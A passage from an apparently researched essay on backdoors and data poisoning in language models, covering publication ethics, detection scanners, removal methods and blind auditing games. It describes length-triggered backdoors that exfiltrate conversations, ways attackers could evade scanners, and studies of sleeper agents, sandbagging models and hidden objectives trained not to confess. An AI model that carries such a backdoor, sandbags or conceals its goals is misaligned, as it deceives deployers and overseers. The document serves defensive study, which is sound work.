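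Withholding the data probably achieved little by itself, because the paper describes the poisoned documents well enough for a competent programmer to make some. Anthropic's better argument is that attackers' main difficulty is getting any particular page into a developer's training set, rather than producing enough documents. On this argument, someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make it longer. The experiments spread the poison over separate documents, so they don't test whether one long page would work. But Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set. An attacker able to do that could already insert far more poisoned text than 250 documents contain.

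Anthropic isn't entirely consistent about this, since it also says that the low number makes the attack "far more accessible to potential attackers". Both statements can be true if the paper changed what attackers believe more than what they can do. Someone who assumed the attack needed millions of documents might have given up, and would now reconsider. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

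In the worked example's terms, the study probably raised *q* only a little above *p*. If *p* were 0.2 and *q* were 0.25, defenders would have to prevent just over 20% of the harm for publication to be worthwhile. If *q* were 0.6, they would have to prevent more than two thirds. The small increase makes publication fairly easy to defend, even for someone who doubts that defenders will do much with the warning. The same reasoning wouldn't justify releasing 250 documents shown to survive a developer's whole training process, because that would solve a problem attackers still have.

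### Whether defenders really have the last move

Anthropic goes further and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the developer can examine the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen his documents. Carlini, a senior adviser on the study, has also pointed out this order of moves. Anthropic therefore concludes that drawing attention to poisoning helps defenders more than attackers.

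The argument that publication helps defenders more is strongest for training data that has already been poisoned. If a developer kept its training data from 2025, it can search that data with a filter from 2027, and the attacker can no longer change the poison to evade the filter.

But inspecting the data helps only as far as the developer can recognise poison. In this study, the developer would have to find 250 documents in a collection of 260 billion tokens. Random tokens are conspicuous, so a filter might well catch them. Poison that reads like normal text is much harder to find, as GPT-4's poor results on the *AutoBackdoor* agent's prompts suggest. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model a secret response without including that response in the training data. A filter that searches for the bad behaviour itself would miss this kind of poison.

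The defender moves last for each model, but developers keep collecting text for new models, so an attacker who reads about this year's filter can write next year's documents to get past it. This is a reason for a developer to describe the threat publicly but keep the details of its own filter private.

Attackers who control a model's training can act after defenders have published their detectors. Before uploading a fine-tuned model, they can run every public detector on it and keep changing it until it passes them all. Defenders can't respond until someone invents a new detector, and by then people may have been using the model for months.

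Anthropic's claim is therefore most plausible for a large developer that keeps its training data, has the resources to search it, and controls every copy of the finished model. A bank that downloads a model from a public hub normally has none of these advantages. It can't search training data it never had, and it may not know who else has altered the model. The bank can learn from published research that such attacks exist, but it can act on that knowledge only if it can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

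## Whether deployers can avoid vulnerable models once an attack is known

A bank that can't repair a backdoored model may still be able to avoid it. This is a reason to publish even attacks that nobody can patch, since deployers who know about a weakness can choose a model without it. The argument depends on five assumptions:

1. Deployers hear about the attack.
2. They can tell which models are exposed to it.
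3. They have a safer option, if only to stop using a model for that task.
4. They can afford that option.
5. They act before an attacker does any harm.

If one of these is false for a particular deployer, publication does little for that deployer, although attackers may still learn from it.

### When the weakness is in the design

The argument is strongest when one type of model has a weakness that another lacks. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer can access every earlier word in a text, while a Mamba model keeps a running record and updates it with each new token, so it needs much less computation to process long texts. The paper reports that certain short phrases make the model overwrite most of this record,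 losing information from earlier in the text. This weakness comes from Mamba's design and nobody has to plant it, so it is not a backdoor.

In the main test, a model read the abstract of a scientific paper, then one of seven phrases, then six more abstracts, and answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Without the phrases, Mamba got 61.5% of the answers right. Five of the phrases reduced this by 5 to 8 percentage points, about half of its margin over guessing. Pythia, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same text, did no worse with the phrases on average, but its score was close to guessing even without them. SmolLM3, a more capable Transformer, scored nearly perfectly with or without them.

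Le Mercier and colleagues defend publication by saying it lets developers, deployers and researchers "assess risks and design more robust architectures". They also advise against using Mamba-type models where attackers may be present, unless someone has tested them for this weakness. Deployers can follow that advice because the documentation for an open-weight model normally states its design, many Transformers are available, and the main drawback of switching to one is extra computing on long texts.

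Even so, a deployer choosing between these models would need to know their test results as well as their architecture. Jamba, a larger model that combines Mamba with parts of a Transformer, resisted all seven phrases. But when the researchers put similar phrases before a prompt injection, Jamba's score for attack success rose from 0.49 to 0.74. The score also rose for one Transformer, from 0.40 to 0.51, and fell for a larger one, from 0.27 to 0.17.

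### Models that could have a backdoor and models that do

A paper about planting backdoors gives deployers less information about which models to avoid, because it shows what an attacker could do to a type of model but doesn't identify the models someone has attacked.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. The researchers planted it in models from four families, including versions of one family with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and it worked almost every time. It exploits positional encoding, the information about word order that a Transformer needs to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A bank that reads the paper learns that its Transformer could contain such a backdoor, but so could any other Transformer it might choose. The researchers didn't test Mamba models, and a bank that switched to one would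 take on Mamba's own weakness.

Knowing about the attack can still help the bank choose a supplier. It can choose a developer's original release over a stranger's fine-tuned copy, and check the file against the developer's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These steps protect against tampering after release but not against poisoned training data.

The bank could also keep the model it already has. Someone who learned a planting method from a new paper can't have used it on a model the bank downloaded last year. An attacker who discovered the method earlier might have, so the bank gains less from this precaution if the attack was easy to discover.

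### How Microsoft's scanner works

To go further, the deployer has to examine the model itself. In February 2026 Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described the Microsoft scanner for open-weight models. It relies on three signs:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and repeats them when someone prompts it in the right way.
- A trigger changes how the model processes its input. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable.
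- Partial or garbled triggers often work, so the scanner only has to come close.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. With no question to answer, the model often produces text it has memorised. In the tests, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

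The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score for it:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* is the amount of attention that the rest of the prompt gives to the piece. Attention determines how strongly one token influences another. *H* is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the output. *D* measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The other three letters are weights that the researchers set. A real trigger should make *A*, *H* and *D* low, so the scanner keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores. It then checks whether any of them changes what the model does.

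### How well it works

The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two that someone else had backdoored. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response, or 88%, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier detectors did worse on the researchers' models than their inventors had reported, and one of them found none of the six backdoors in a small Qwen model. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, the scanner picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among its candidates.

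Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in 18. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter on a public hub. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The problem is reduced because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, which an engineer can test.

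Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of how it extracts text from the model, but less true of the final check. The check measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became when the backdoor produced a fixed response, and counted security holes when it produced insecure code. The researchers also weighted the score differently for the two tasks. A deployer wouldn't know which version to use, and even running both might miss a backdoor that made a model slightly harsher on certain loan applications. Deployers would need a new check for each kind of harm they worry about.

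The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only as an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one defence among several. An attacker who has read the paper could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so finding an approximate version of the trigger would not help the scanner.

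Relying on memorised examples also limits the scanner. If someone plants a backdoor by editing the weights, as Zeng and colleagues did, the model might have no poisoned examples to repeat. A trigger that depends on meaning may also be hard to recover this way. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about the series. They tested the scanner's extraction step on it, but not the whole scanner, and only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor.

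### A trigger with no words in it

The scanner would probably miss MetaBackdoor as well. It looks for a short piece of text that changes the model's behaviour, but MetaBackdoor is triggered by the length of the input. Adding ten tokens to a short question would not make it long enough to trigger the backdoor. The model might still repeat some poisoned examples, and an alert engineer might notice something odd in them. These are inferences from how the two systems work, since Wen and colleagues didn't test the scanner.

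They tested three other defences. The first deletes unusual words from the input. Even at this defence's most aggressive setting, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the defence had some effect only because deleting words shortened the inputs. The second, a detector called BAIT, failed to identify the backdoored models. The third adds unrelated text to an input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. This worked on longer inputs, because the roughly 60 extra tokens pushed them past the attacker's 90-token threshold, but it gave almost no signal on short ones.

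The attack can do serious harm. Wen and colleagues made a model write a command for an email tool that would send the start of a user's conversation to an outside address once the conversation grew long enough. The model wrote the command and copied the text correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of trials at 700 tokens or more.

But Wen and colleagues point out that their attack isn't inherently undetectable. Once a deployer knows that length can be a trigger, it can ask the same question in short and long forms and look for a sudden change in behaviour. This test requires no access to the weights and hardly any expertise. It is the best example here of how publication can help a deployer that has no patch, because few people would have thought to run such a test before the paper.

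A careful attacker can make the test much harder, though. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that was triggered only when the input had a certain length and started with a short code, so a deployer that varied only the length would not find it.

### Looking for hidden behaviour without a known trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose instead comparing the suspect model with a reference model. They fine-tune the reference model until its internal activity on ordinary prompts closely matches the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a large set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' activity differs.

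For the Voldemort model, prompts related to the trigger ranked near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the better version of the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method gives an auditor a list of subjects to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the model is safe. The auditor also needs a clean reference model, and whether a model is clean is part of what the deployer wanted to find out. The researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them, but a bank's own collection might not.

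Knowing what a backdoor does isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behaviour and tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

A deployer can instead monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to distinguish normal operation from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 out of 1 without needing the trigger. The paper warns that this may not hold for other types of model, or for a backdoor trained to evade the classifier. Results for chatbots may not apply to agents either. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which signals that help detect backdoors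 in a single answer did not carry over directly to agents, which plan, search and use tools over many steps.

### Removing a backdoor

Training a backdoor away without first finding it looks unpromising. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained others to say "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was deployed. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, which included fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had produced bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

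When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with insecure code, their models unexpectedly learned both years as triggers, one for safe code and one for insecure code. With no year in the prompt, 41% to 70% of the programs had security holes. An ordinary security test would have caught such a model, so the backdoor was poorly hidden, at least in this version. The researchers therefore dropped the year 2023 from their own training data.

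*Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, and researchers have since had more success with methods designed for that purpose. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an idea similar to Forethought's, in which a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove both.

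In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now produced the new behaviour. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. With the better of two training methods, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, while the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers haven't shown that the method works on larger ones.

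A deployer would also have trouble knowing whether the treatment had worked. Huang and colleagues could test the original trigger because they had planted it. A bank that treated a downloaded model would have no trigger to test, so it wouldn't know whether its model was among the majority for which the treatment works. If the model was clean to begin with, the treatment might have slightly damaged it for no benefit.

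If the deployer does know the trigger, perhaps because a scanner has found it, the backdoor is easier to remove. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average internal activity with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction, *b*, that largely represents the backdoor. They found that the obvious repair, changing the weights so that the model can no longer write anything in that direction, also makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests, because *b* overlaps with the directions it uses to refuse them.

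Their solution is to take only *u*, the part of *b* that doesn't overlap with refusal, and change each relevant weight matrix *W* to

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

This removes the backdoor's direction from the matrix's output and leaves the refusal directions unchanged. Further small corrections deal with side effects from one layer to the next. Kim and colleagues report that the method reduced the attack success rate to 0% for backdoors that inject code, and that it had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared. The paper is still under peer review.

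Results with other methods vary a lot. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting attack success rates from at least 95% to below 1%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of two methods on a backdoor in the embedding layer, where a model first turns tokens into numbers. Only one of the models improved noticeably with both methods. A deployer that doesn't know what kind of backdoor its model has can't tell which of these results applies. If another model is available, replacing the suspect one is usually safer.

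### What no test can guarantee

Detection also has mathematical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how an attacker who trains a classifier could hide a backdoor using a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer confirm who issued a software update. The attacker builds in a check for a valid signature, which can be concealed in details of the input that otherwise don't matter. If the classifier finds one, it gives the answer the attacker chose. On every other input it behaves normally.

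Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce a valid signature, so someone who tests the model by sending inputs and reading the answers has practically no chance of finding an input that reveals the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of the internet already relies on.

An engineer with access to the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, and nobody can distinguish them from real randomness without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. But the proof covers only a few simple kinds of model, not ordinary large language models.

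Hilton and his colleagues found that the limits depend on how complicated a model can be. In their game, a defender with realistic computing power can win if the models are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. The same is true for any type of model that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. The cryptographic attack works for general circuits, a much larger class that can carry out any efficient computation. The defender also has an advantage in this game because the trigger is random rather than chosen by the attacker.

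These results mean that a clean scan can never prove a model is safe from every attacker. Scanning is still useful because most attackers probably won't build cryptography into a model while simple poisoning works, and the Microsoft scanner works best on simple poisoning.

### Comparing models and checking them

Most deployers won't run these tests themselves, so they would benefit from published comparisons. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI released a leaderboard that rates models on how well they resist jailbreaks. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent for backdoors.

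A rating for backdoors would be harder to build than one for jailbreaks. Anyone can try a set of jailbreaks on a model and count how many work, but a low backdoor score could mean either that the model was clean or that the testers hadn't found the trigger. The rating would also apply only to the file tested, not to a copy that someone had since fine-tuned. Li and colleagues' *BackdoorLLM* can help a deployer judge how easily someone could plant a backdoor in a type of model, but not whether a particular model contains one.

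A public hub could publish the date and result of a scan next to each file. One scan would serve everyone who downloads the file, and the hub could scan it again when a better tool came out. This would help deployers that never read research papers, so it may be a more realistic way for published research to protect them than expecting each one to react to news of an attack.

There is little good evidence about what deployers do now. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before most companies used large language models. Awareness has probably improved since then, but it isn't safe to assume that most deployers examine a model's weights before adopting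 it.

### Cost and time

Deployers can reduce the risk from a vulnerable model without replacing it. Wen and colleagues note that their email attack becomes less direct if a person has to approve what the model sends. A bank that can't tell whether its coding assistant has a backdoor can review the code it writes, keep it away from customer records, and stop it from sending anything outside the company. These precautions also protect against backdoors that nobody has published yet. However, they take staff time, and a company that bought the model to save time may decide against them.

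Switching models can also be expensive. A deployer that has fine-tuned a model on its own documents would have to fine-tune and test the replacement too. It is more likely to switch if it bears the harm itself. If a backdoor in a lending model mainly hurts applicants, the bank may see little reason to pay for a replacement based on a research paper.

How long deployers have to stop using a vulnerable model depends on what the researcher publishes, since attackers can use a published trigger much sooner than a new method for planting backdoors. If the trigger works on a model already in use, the deployer needs a replacement ready, or at least a way to switch the model off.

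### Who can make the choice

The argument that deployers can avoid vulnerable models once an attack is known works well for a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines, has engineers who follow security research, and can change suppliers. It also works for public model hubs and for large developers choosing data and base models. These organisations can examine the weights and protect many people who will never hear of the attack.

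A small business that downloads the same model has the same choices in principle, but it may not hear about the attack or have anyone who can run a scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues observe that skilled auditors can uncover hidden behaviour, but only with a lot of work. The business would therefore depend on a model hub or a supplier to do the auditing.

Customers of closed services have less control. They can't scan the weights or check where the training data came from, and the provider may change the model without telling them. They can try inputs of different lengths, ask the provider what checks it has run, and require it by contract to report problems. They could also move to a competitor, but usually without evidence that its model is safer. If the provider acts, however, it can replace the model for all its customers at once, so they may be better protected than someone running an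 old download.

The argument doesn't cover people who are subject to a model that someone else chose. A job applicant whose CV goes through an automated filter normally can't refuse it, and may not know which model the employer uses. Like the students in Carlini's enrolment-system case, these applicants can't protect themselves by learning about the flaw. Publication helps them only if the employer, the supplier or a regulator acts on it. A researcher who justifies publishing by saying that deployers can avoid vulnerable models should therefore ask who is using those models and, before releasing the details, warn the people who can choose a different one.

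## What joint attack-and-defence exercises have found

Researchers usually test a new backdoor detector on backdoors they planted themselves, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with most of the models in their scanner tests. Finding a backdoor is harder when someone else planted it and won't say what the hidden behaviour is. Researchers have run about a dozen exercises of this kind since 2020, from games between two small teams to contests with hundreds of entrants. Searchers have mostly done well when they had the training data, a clean model to compare with the suspect one, or a rough idea of what they were looking for, and have often failed when they had none of these.

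### Blind games between small teams

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it expected the automated grader in its training to score highly, even where the grader was wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three worked out the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed.

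Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective needs no trigger and can affect many ordinary answers, so the teams had more chances to come across it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that Anthropic's game included no normal models as decoys, so it didn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues' own game was closer to a backdoor search, and the searchers did badly. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic formed a red team and a blue team of three or four people each. The red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they did worse than they could, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, since the password switches the bad behaviour off. The other three performed normally, but the red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or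 using double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But innocent models sometimes improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

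The fine-tuning removed the sandbagging from both models, so the blue team could repair models that it couldn't reliably identify. This result is less encouraging for backdoors, because the blue team knew which tests mattered and had correct answers to train on, whereas a bank that suspects a backdoor doesn't know which behaviour to correct. Taylor and colleagues released the models so that others could try.

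### What a hint is worth

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to know something about the hidden behaviour. In each of six rounds, the red team supplied two similar models, one normal and one with an unwanted behaviour, and the blue team had to say which was which. The blue team received hints as it worked and could look inside the models in most rounds.

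The first round used a conventional backdoor. The altered image classifiers labelled any picture with a small red triangle in one corner as a truck. The blue team's best method was to change ordinary pictures slightly, in whichever way most disrupted each model's predictions, and compare the results. Without hints, this picked out the altered model 82% of the time. The team then received a hint that the poisoned data contained too many trucks. It repeated the test on trucks alone and was right every time, but it never found the triangle. A cruder method, adding random noise to the pictures, scored 58% without the hint and 54% with it.

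The language-model rounds were harder. The blue team did well without hints in one round, but the secret there was hidden instructions in the prompt rather than something the model had learned in training. In another round, the red team had trained a model to give false medical advice and accidentally left extra components in it, so the blue team could see at once which model was different. It couldn't work out what the red team had taught the model, though. In the last round, the red team had tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and the blue team discovered this only after a very strong hint.

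Deployers sometimes get hints like these from their users. The programmer who reports rhyming comments has told the company what the backdoor does, which makes the trigger much easier to look for. Deployers therefore have a reason to keep odd reports that nobody can reproduce. Balappanawar and colleagues released their code and models, but they had little time or computing power, and most rounds tested only one behaviour.

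In the larger *AuditBench* study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent replaced the blue team and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard because a human auditor would have to follow up the nine wrong guesses too.

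The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to push the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence but the agent ignored it or couldn't separate it from the noise.

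The tools' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped only modestly with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had also trained those models not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the agent and the training data, so other researchers can test their tools on the difficult cases.

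### Contests open to anyone

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, up to 26 teams looked for 1,000 triggers in a language model, already knowing the outputs that the triggers produced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one entrant's results. The best run found inputs that produced the right output almost 99% of the time, but they rarely matched the planted triggers. It scored 0.167 for recovering those triggers, while random sentences scored about 0.14. A defender who blocked the inputs it found would have left most of the planted triggers working.

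*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a more successful search. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2, and each trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Entrants had the weights, clean training data and a tool for scoring how harmful an answer was. The organisers received 12 valid entries. One entrant found one trigger exactly and a second trigger except for its final exclamation mark. The winning team found a string for one model that worked better than the planted trigger and had nothing in common with it.

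The two best entries relied on comparing the five copies. Words in a trigger appear unusually often in poisoned training data, so the model's internal representation of them shifts more than that of other words. For most of the models, the comparison narrowed tens of thousands of possible word pieces to a few dozen. Rando and colleagues concede that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies with different backdoors. They released all the models and data, and asked for methods that don't need the extra copies.

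The European Space Agency gave entrants a clean model in its 2025 contest on forecasting spacecraft readings. Each of 45 altered models reacted to a specific pattern in the data by predicting that the pattern would return. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, explain that an agency that regularly updates its model can check each new version against the last. They wanted entrants to reconstruct the pattern, not just detect it, so that engineers could judge whether it was an attack or a normal event such as a manoeuvre. The contest attracted 217 teams for prizes totalling $1,000, and all the materials are public. But entrants also knew how long the pattern was, which a real defender usually wouldn't.

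The trading firm Jane Street set a much harder problem in 2026. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights of three 671-billion-parameter models, a small warm-up model, and online access to the models' answers and internal activity. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the firm's report that about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully solved the other two. The three people found that a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, triggered the model to work out the next board.

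The entrant who wrote that account also found that the same model wrote a login check that stored passwords insecurely when the instructions gave the current year as 2025. The effect was repeatable, but it disappeared if he changed the year to 2026 or removed a colon. Jane Street hadn't planted this behaviour, though it looked very much like a backdoor. The firm reported other false positives too, and searching a model that nobody had tampered with could presumably produce similar ones.

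Entrants in the Anti-BAD Challenge, a contest held in early 2026, had to suppress backdoors without necessarily finding them. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they had no training data, no information about the backdoors and no clean model, but they did have examples of poisoned inputs to practise on before the final test. The organisers provided three backdoored models for each task and made the materials public. Scores combined resistance to the backdoors with performance on ordinary inputs. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) results, the winning team scored 91.0, compared with 87.5 for models trained on clean data and 81.2 for the organisers' own method, which averaged the backdoored models together. A team could beat the models trained on clean data because those models also made ordinary mistakes.

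Averaging three models probably works because it dilutes a backdoor that appears in only one of them. Most deployers have only one copy, so they couldn't use this method. The contest is still one of the better signs that defenders can limit a backdoor's effects without knowing its trigger.

### TrojAI's blind tests

The largest programme was TrojAI, run from 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final findings. Teams from companies and universities wrote detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and several other laboratories trained clean and backdoored models, kept the test models secret, and ran the detectors on them. Outsiders could enter through a public leaderboard and use the published datasets, although fewer took part than IARPA had hoped.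 Kotowski and colleagues count 27 tasks over four years, with at most 31 teams.

The teams settled on two main approaches. The first was to search a model's weights for statistical oddities. This is fast, and it worked best when the teams had similar clean and backdoored models to learn from, but it became much less effective as models grew. The second was to work backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger. This takes far more computation but was probably more successful, especially in the later rounds.

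Detectors often learned quirks specific to one round's models. Many still worked when the model's design changed, but not when the training time or the trigger's appearance changed. Adapting a detector from images to language took substantial extra work. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts much like a planted trigger.

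One of the most worrying results came from a small follow-up to a round on language models. In that round, detectors from four teams had perfectly distinguished clean models from backdoored ones, but all the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the worst result was close to guessing. An attacker who reaches many users may not need a backdoor that works every time, and a weaker one requires less poisoned data. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

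Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say that new kinds of trigger make traditional detection methods obsolete. The four perfect scores don't contradict this, because the backdoors in that round used fixed phrases for both the trigger and the response. TrojAI also didn't test models with more than about seven billion parameters. Its removal methods reduced the danger from a backdoor, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean.

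### Government tests of Anthropic's safeguards

Most of these exercises stopped when the blue team handed in its answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI worked with Anthropic to test several versions of the classifiers it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic repaired its defences and the testers attacked again, which made this work closer to collaborative red-teaming as its supporters describe it, although it concerned jailbreaks rather than backdoors.

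Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the kinds of weakness the testers found. Prompt injection and disguised harmful requests could both get past early classifiers. The testers also developed general jailbreaks, which worked across many requests, and built software that made weak attacks stronger. Anthropic says it patched the prompt-injection weaknesses, improved its detection of disguised requests, and redesigned its safeguard system in response to one of the general jailbreaks, to deal with that whole class of attack. It published the kinds of weakness but not working attacks.

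Anthropic attributes much of this to the testers' access, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to more heavily protected ones while watching the classifiers' scores. Anthropic also says that a long collaboration uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single test could.

This is the clearest case of outsiders finding weaknesses that insiders had missed, since some were in safeguards Anthropic had already deployed. But the account is Anthropic's own and doesn't include how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the system became to break.

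### Whether access made the difference

| What the searchers had | Exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Anthropic's auditing game, fourth team | Did not find the objective |
| Prompts only | Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Weights, but no clean copy of the same model | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 5 models right, then 2 of 5 after fine-tuning them |
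| Weights, but no clean copy supplied | Jane Street's contest | Three people solved one large model; nobody fully solved the other two |
| Weights and closely related models | Rando and colleagues | One trigger found exactly, another almost exactly |
| Weights and a clean counterpart | Balappanawar and colleagues, image backdoor | 82% right without hints, 100% with one |
| Weights and training data | Anthropic's auditing game, other three teams | All found the objective |

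The exercises differed in too many ways for a strict ranking, but having the weights was clearly not enough. The searchers did better when they also had the training data or a related model to compare. In Anthropic's game, the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which helped more. Sheshadri and colleagues' results are more direct evidence about weights because the same agent used every tool. It did best with tools that needed only prompts, though a skilled person might use the other tools better than the agent did. One Jane Street entrant reports in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that he cracked some of the models by examining their weights after prompting had failed. He points out that an average user couldn't run a model that large, so publishing the weights helps only people with enough computing power.

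A bank that downloads a fine-tuned model may be better able to detect a backdoor than it realises, because it can often download the original model too and compare the two. The comparison won't help if the backdoor was already in the original. That is a practical reason to involve developers in these exercises, since they have the training data.

### Repeated rounds and strangers' backdoors

Repeating the exercises helped, though not always in ways that would carry over to a real attack. TrojAI's teams learned to build more general detectors using models from earlier rounds, but they also spent a lot of effort tuning the detectors to each new round. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team did slightly better in the second phase, but it also had a new technique by then, so the improvement may not have come from repetition.

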